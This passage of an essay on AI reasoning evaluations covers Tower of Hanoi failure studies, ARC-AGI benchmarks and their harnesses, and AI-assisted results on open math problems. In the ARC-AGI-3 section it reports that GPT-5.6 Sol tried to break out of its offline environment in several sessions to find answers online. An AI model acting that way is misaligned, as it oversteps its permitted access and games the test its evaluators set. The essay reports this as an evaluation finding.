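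To test whether models failed because they ran out of output space, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together struggled from four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule. These results are rough because there were only ten trials at each size, but they make it unlikely that a shortage of output space caused most of the failures.

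Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would solve the puzzle with fifteen disks, instead of listing the moves. The models did very well, although there were too few trials for a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably in the training data. They compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. A person who wants the puzzle solved should accept the program, but it is weak evidence that the model worked out the method, because the model could have copied it from a textbook.

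### Accumulating errors

The greater chance of a mistake in a longer solution only partly explains Apple's results. The models' accuracy per move must also have fallen as the puzzles grew. A first error around move 40 suggests an accuracy of roughly 97.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 46% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it.

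Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a possible reason. The networks behind language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token should influence the next one. If a model gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens, the errors can build up over a long task until a wrong token wins. Raju and Netrapalli turned this idea into a formula with two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of noise (r) and one for the number of ways to go wrong (q). When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

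accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Independent errors at a constant rate that also gave 63% at 100 steps would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The formula therefore describes a model that is almost perfect on short tasks and then deteriorates quickly.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks and three models. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with ten disks and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized list would not work. They also gave the model a rule for finding which disk to move, which was to write the move's number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell sharply as c increased,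 and the formula fitted the fall well. Because the model did not have to work out a solution, Raju and Netrapalli infer that small errors had accumulated.

Golikov and colleagues found a related effect when they asked models to solve several unrelated AIME problems in one answer and marked only the last. All five open models did worse on a problem when it came after others. In some of these models, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers was still on the earlier problems.

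Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on ordinary addition is an important exception to the noise explanation. The formula failed completely there, but it fitted once the instructions forced the model to use one particular method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. That would be a flaw in how it solves the problem, closer to the mixture of partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in older models.

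Shojaee and colleagues are right that the models could not reliably follow a procedure, but Raju and Netrapalli show that this need not mean the models lacked the procedure. If noise causes the failures, they should become rarer when testers make it easier for a model to focus. In multiplication, Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors when Raju and Netrapalli had it label each digit with its place in the number, and it outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had ordinary instructions. Still, accumulated errors are just as damaging as a missing procedure for someone who needs a system to work unsupervised through thousands of steps.

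### Tests on later models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. These included the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing and checker jumping, as well as others such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They report that accuracy was again high on small problems and fell rapidly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They also found that longer reasoning did not reliably help.

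Utsho and colleagues argue that a system with genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this. Like the calculation above, it raises the accuracy of each step to the power 2ⁿ − 1, so accuracy falls sharply even when the solver uses the right method throughout. They also define the point of collapse as the puzzle size at which accuracy drops fastest, but any declining curve has such a point, so finding one is not evidence of a special kind of failure. Their finding that improvements on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others is more relevant, because a general reasoning ability should help with several.

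In Jiang and Zhai's tests, GPT-5.4's effort shrank on the longest puzzles, much as models' effort did in Apple's study. At the low reasoning setting, it used an average of 1,545 tokens on the second wording of lines with up to 1,024 people, but only 910 on lines of 2,048. Its accuracy on the longer lines was 53.0%, about the same as guessing. At the high setting, it used 16,641 tokens and reached only 65.0%, so writing more was not enough to solve the puzzles reliably. The longest puzzles were also presented differently, so length may not be the only cause.

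None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so their thresholds don't establish limits on current models. A model that solves the puzzle with ten disks when its predecessor failed at eight has improved, but it may have become more accurate at each step without learning a new method. Going from eight disks to ten about quadruples the number of moves, so handling two more disks can require a large gain in reliability.

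### Whether people fail in the same way

Defenders of language models often reply that people make similar mistakes. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2024) compared models and people on logic problems whose content either fitted or conflicted with what people believe. People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. An example is the argument that all cats are animals and some animals have fur, so some cats have fur. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since the furry animals might all be dogs. The models showed the same tendency, and both groups did better when the content supported the correct logical answer.

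People are sensitive to a problem's content and can still reason, so the same sensitivity in a model does not prove that it cannot reason. It also does not show that models reason as people do. Models learned from human writing, which contains many arguments that people accepted for the wrong reasons, so imitation could produce the same errors.

The resemblance also depends on the task. In the riddle experiment, people tended to miss the tricks, while the models tended to find tricks where there were none. People were at a disadvantage on the real riddles because the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had read many of them. The plain questions were new to both, so familiarity cannot explain why people did better on them.

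Comparing models with people is fair only if both work under similar conditions. A person who wrote out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without looking at the disks would probably make a mistake somewhere, but the Apple study had no human baseline, so it doesn't show how soon. With real disks, the person would see the position after every move. Conditions in the riddle experiment were also unequal, because the people had unlimited time and the models had no extended reasoning. To find out how much of the difference in performance this explains, researchers could let the models reason at length or give people only a few seconds per riddle.

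## Testing how quickly a system learns something new: the ARC-AGI benchmarks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. A program might beat every human at Go after millions of practice games and still be unable to learn a simple card game.

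Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. A simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over many tasks of: generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system has at the start, and experience is the information it gets while learning the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that knowledge and experience have prepared the system for. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. The first is more intelligent by this definition, although both would get the same score on a test of final skill. Like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the full formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

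Chollet's definition is about jobs that developers don't have time to prepare a system for. For other jobs, an employer could fairly object that only skill matters, however the system acquired it. Comparing prior knowledge is a harder problem. A language model has trained on trillions of tokens before it sees a test, while a person brings years of life and a brain shaped by evolution, and there is no common unit for the two. To get around this, Chollet wrote tasks for which very little prior knowledge is useful.

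### Grid puzzles

Chollet released a set of such tasks in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this small invented example, each digit stands for a color and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
0 4 0     0 0 0     7 0 0     0 0 0     0 5 8     ? ? ?
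0 0 0  →  0 0 0     0 0 2  →  0 0 0     0 0 8  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 4 0     0 0 0     7 0 2     0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The first pair fits several rules. The 4 might have fallen to the bottom or moved down exactly two rows, or the whole grid might have flipped upside down. The second pair rules out the flip, which would have left the 2 in the middle row, and the two-row move, which would have pushed it off the grid. Falling to the bottom fits both pairs.

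The test grid has two 8s in its third column. Most people would stack them, giving a middle row of 0 0 8 and a bottom row of 0 5 8. The examples don't rule out both 8s landing in the same cell, but people do, because they know that solid objects don't merge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, calls this "core knowledge" in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Core knowledge includes basic ideas about objects and geometry, and the puzzles are meant to require no other knowledge. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colors, and each has its own rule.

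In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. Their scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024).

That changed in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of 100 puzzles within a $10,000 computing limit. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, so the format was familiar, but the model still had to find rules it had not been shown.

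ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best competition entry scored 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results the foundation released on December 4, 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

The competition systems had to run offline on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. In that system, several copies of an open language model separately wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another step inspected their solutions and revised the answers. Faisal reports that a much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. It is almost 9,000 times smaller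 than DeepSeek-V3, so many of these puzzles evidently don't require vast knowledge.

But people built these systems for one format, and the foundation suspects that general models have overfitted to that format too. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore no longer good evidence that a system can learn something new.

### Games without instructions

The foundation replaced the puzzles with games in ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game uses only some of these controls. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Language models receive the grid as text.

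Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Testers tell a language model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to do it. Each game has at least six levels, the first of which is easy. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes several precautions against solving the games by other means:

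- The games contain no numbers, letters, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".
- The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together.
- Random moves should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Opening levels are an exception, and random play wins the first level of a public game called ls20 once in 355 tries.

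The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, and 55 are fully private and used for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2.

### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first attempt.

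ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarizes the result as "Humans score 100%." This is true in that some people could finish each game, but a typical person would not finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Scoring by the number of moves

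ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs on first contact with a game. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the middle one as the human baseline. If the baseline is h moves and the model used a moves, then

level score = (h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 10 moves gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason at length or run code between moves without losing points.

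The formula treats h/a as no higher than 1.15, which limits the credit for beating people. (Squaring 1.15 gives a maximum of 132% for a level, although the text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115%. Neither version can push a game's score above 100%, because a separate rule limits it to the weighted share of levels completed.)

Later levels count for more. The first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. This is how the scoring would work for a hypothetical five-level game in which a model completes the first four levels:

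| Level | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.59 out of a possible 15, so the model gets 37% for a game in which it completed four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

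A score therefore depends on which levels a model completed and how many moves it used, not on the share of games it solved. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using four times as many moves as the baseline, would score (1/4)² × 1/15, or about 0.4%.

### From below 1% to saturation in six months

The leading models scored below 1% in March 2026, although published launch figures differ. The foundation's announcement gave 0.26% for "frontier AI" without naming a model. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 0.37% as the best score. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* gives a best score of 0.51%, presumably the same Opus result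 rounded differently. The foundation may have revised its scores after the launch. The differences are small compared with later gains.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
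| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December scores come from Faisal. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated with the Provider Adapter and can hardly separate the best models. It still separates them with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points.

### How earlier models failed

Between the launch and July, the foundation studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

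The most frequent failure was noticing what a control did without working out how to use it. In a game called cd82, Opus had learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these facts into the plan of turning the container the right way and then dipping it.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching keys, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. In other cases, the models mistook games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. This is what one would expect from imitation, since the models applied familiar patterns because of superficial resemblances.

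Sometimes a model won a level despite having the rules wrong. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while working from the mistaken premise that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus failed by settling on a theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others and did not act on it. The foundation had to run GPT-5.5 in a special testing mode that made it describe its thinking, so its replays may not fully represent the scored run.

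### What a model remembers between moves

Some of these failures may have had more to do with memory than with learning. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score because the model had finished ordinary video games such as Pokémon FireRed. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

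OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it didn't have to work out the game again at each turn.

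This score is not comparable with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which The Decoder reported it had beaten. Opus's score was for the harder semi-private games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%.

The foundation now publishes results for both arrangements. Its Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own tools for managing a long conversation, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

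| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With the adapter, effort makes almost no difference to the score.

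In the last row, the adapter raised the model's score by more than 61 points even though reasoning was turned off, which should have left little private reasoning to retain. If that setting works as its name suggests, most of this gain probably came from how the adapter manages the conversation. Retained reasoning may therefore not fully explain the gains at the other levels either.

### Harnesses that write programs

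Other developers changed much more than the model's memory. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model first decides what objects the grid contains and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far in the game, and uses it to plan the next moves. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

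With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% with the official harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or more reasoning to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. This inflates the totals somewhat, but it can't account for GPT-5.6 Sol's 82-point rise.

Soon afterward, the developer Jeremy Berman found that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, did not need Schema's instructions. He gave it a coding environment, a command for making moves and a file that recorded what had happened. According to 凤凰网, the model scored 96.2% on the public games. It wrote 269 programs without being asked to write any. It wrote a program to read the grid in all 25 games, a search function in 23 and a working simulator in 9.

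With Berman's setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% and used about three times as many moves. In 7 of its 25 sessions, the model also tried to get out of its closed environment and look for answers online. The environment had no internet connection, but the attempts show why testers need to control a model's access to tools as well as its memory.

### Whether the gap belongs to the model or its software

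The foundation started with a minimal harness because people can put their own understanding of the games into the software, and the score then partly measures that human understanding. To show this, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In a fairer trial, a team at Duke University built a harness around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that specially built harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress toward AGI.

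Later results weaken that conclusion. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Frieder's system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The competition used hidden games, so these harnesses worked on games their designers had not seen, although people had still prepared them for this kind of game. Better models also seem to matter more than hand-crafted tools. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs credited its gains halfway through the competition to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-crafted tools hurt performance.

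The objection about human help hardly applies to the Provider Adapter, because it gives the model no advice about playing games. It lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as the human testers could. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions they were not trained for. A person who forgot every plan after each move, except for a few written notes, would also play badly.

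A defender of the Standard harness can argue that the model may write any notes, so failing to record what it will need is a weakness in the model, and one that would matter in long jobs. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can score well with good notes. The Standard harness also tests every company's models in the same way, whereas the adapter depends on features that differ between companies and on reasoning that the foundation can't read. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

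Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of software help, but Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder ones. Most of that difference must come from the model rather than the software.

The adapter score seems the better guide to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since learners can normally remember their own thoughts. The Standard score is better for comparing companies and for judging whether a model knows what to write down. Results from Schema show what a model can do when people supply a good method. Whether people supply the method is becoming less important as models such as Opus 5 start using similar methods without instruction.

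### Astra's notes and tools

Astra's replays look very different from GPT-5.5's. Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, with symbols for the objects, their positions and the moves it planned. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P gives the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. In another it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two colored mechanisms.

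These notes suggest that Astra had formed a model of the game, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do. Convincing notes can still be wrong, but playing the game tests them, since a plan based on the wrong rules would usually fail.

ARC Prize also let Astra run code in a harness called PRO-LONG. For tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding a path, then added others for combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. That comparison would soon show whether Astra had wrongly guessed a game's rules from a superficial resemblance to a game like Breakout. The foundation treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

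### Fewer moves than people

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. It now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

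The baseline is fairly demanding because it includes only people who completed the level, which leaves out many weaker players on hard levels. But the testers earned a bonus for finishing games and none for using fewer moves, so some may have clicked around instead of stopping to think. Astra could also spend as long on a move as its settings allowed without lowering its score.

The run at maximum effort was not cost-efficient. It cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games, whereas the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. *ARC-AGI-3* describes time and computing as resources an intelligent system should use sparingly, but the benchmark's score counts only moves.

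The score also covers only part of Chollet's formula. It counts moves, which measure experience with the new game, but leaves out prior knowledge, which for Astra includes whatever its training data contained about games and programming. The designers tried to make such knowledge useless by avoiding familiar symbols and existing games. They could not stop a company from generating thousands of similar games and training on them, a risk that *ARC-AGI-3* describes. If that happened, Astra had less to learn during the test than its low number of moves suggests.

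### Why the foundation does not call it AGI

Under the criterion published in April, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency on private games it has not seen before. Astra did this on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter. A system that only matched new games to familiar ones would probably fail, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence against that kind of imitation, but weaker evidence against extensive practice on similar games, which could produce much the same score.

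It also casts doubt on one of the foundation's own views. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on their answers. The games give little feedback beyond the completion of a level, and their rules were chosen so that they should be new to models. A defender of the view could reply that the games need only everyday ideas about objects and movement, which are common in training text, but combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way is much of what people mean by learning something new.

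ARC Prize called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games cover a small part of those skills. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas many human skills involve other people, uncertain results or poorly defined goals.

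ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months with the adapter. The foundation had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so it did not change its position after seeing Astra's score. Critics could still complain that it raises the standard whenever a system meets it. The foundation describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, which requires a new test each time systems close part of that gap. This makes the series much better at showing that a system is not AGI than at showing that one is.

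The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. The ARC-AGI-3 games had solutions that their designers knew and at least two ordinary people had found. A test of invention will need a way to score ideas its designers have not thought of.

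## Using problems nobody had solved

An open problem is the strictest check for contamination, because it has no known answer for a model to copy. GSM1k and the ARC-AGI-3 games had solutions that their creators knew, so those solutions could have leaked. A solution to an open problem could have leaked only if someone had already published one that the experts overlooked.

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post, gives a small illustration. A mathematician had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry. A couple of days later, the blogger asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open, which presumably matches its training text.

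Open problems have other drawbacks as a benchmark. Nobody can set their difficulty in advance, each problem can be used only once, and a person often helps the model. The evidence is therefore a collection of separate cases, and each has to be examined to determine what the model contributed and what any person did.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant at a point is a number calculated from how fast each output changes as each input changes. If that number is not zero, no two inputs very close to the point give the same output, so one can undo the map near that point, recovering the input from the output. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number at every point, one can undo the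 map everywhere, using another polynomial map.

With one input, the determinant is just the slope. A polynomial with a constant, nonzero slope is a straight line, such as 2x + 1, and can always be undone. The conjecture extends this to any number of inputs. To refute it, one needs a map with a constant, nonzero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output.

The mathematician Terence Tao sets out such a map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With inputs x, y and z, its three outputs are

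- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

For the input (0, 0, −1/4), every term with an x or a y in it disappears and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the outputs are

- first: (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- second: −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
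- third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different inputs give the same output, so nobody can undo this map. (A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives the same output again.)

It remains to check the determinant. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), the rates of change are as follows.

| | as x changes | as y changes | as z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second output | −3/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

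The determinant of this table is 1 × ((−3/4) × 0 − 1 × 2) = −2. Repeating the calculation with x, y and z instead of numbers gives −2 at every point, because all the terms containing them cancel. That takes longer by hand, but algebra software does it almost instantly.

Tao thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. The map has degree seven in three variables, so its determinant can have terms up to degree 18. A polynomial of that size has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently a slip.) Tao compares this with the 120 coefficients of one degree-seven polynomial. The map has three polynomials, so 360 is a fairer figure, but there are still far more equations than coefficients to adjust.

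This is stronger evidence against a blind search than against one guided by some structure, and the map does have a structure. Tao explains it using the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example, the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as (t − 1), (t − 2) or (t − 3) times a different quadratic in each case, so three inputs give the same output. One can still undo the multiplication locally, because a small change to the factors moves the three roots only slightly and it stays clear which root belonged to the linear factor. The difficulty is cutting the space of factor pairs down to one equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao gives a cut that works, but he has no completely satisfying geometric explanation of why it does.

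People worked out this account afterward, so it doesn't show how the model found the map. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the result on social media. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. That wording leaves it unclear how much of the search the model did alone. Ramos and colleagues also verified the map with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, so the result itself is beyond doubt. The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and is still open in two.

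### Points one unit apart

The model worked more independently on the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by choosing a different distance on the grid. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 8n pairs. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, and the best choice gives about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts agreed.

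In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. It showed that there are arbitrarily large arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was trying on a collection of Erdős problems. Nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or built software to guide its search for a proof.

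Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a series of increasingly complicated number systems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine outside mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) say the model first generated the proof "in one shot". People then used another AI tool to improve the writing.

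People chose the problem and checked the result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that one person ran the model and two others verified the proof. The nine outsiders then simplified the proof. Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime number could replace the many that the model had used. The original proof gave no value for δ, and the simplified one gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. OpenAI reports that Sawin has since raised the value to 0.014, which is the subject of *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

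### The Riemann hypothesis

The third case is the most famous and the hardest to interpret. The Riemann zeta function is an infinite sum, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, it limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. A single additional exception would refute the hypothesis, but checking zeros one at a time could never prove it, because there are infinitely many.

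Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but improved a related result during the attempt. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros are where Riemann said, and Claude used decades of earlier work to raise this lower bound to 67.2%.

On November 20, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that this took months of repeated, expert-guided work. The proof therefore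 shows what a strong number theorist and a model can do together, but it can't show what the model would have done alone.

The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
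- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

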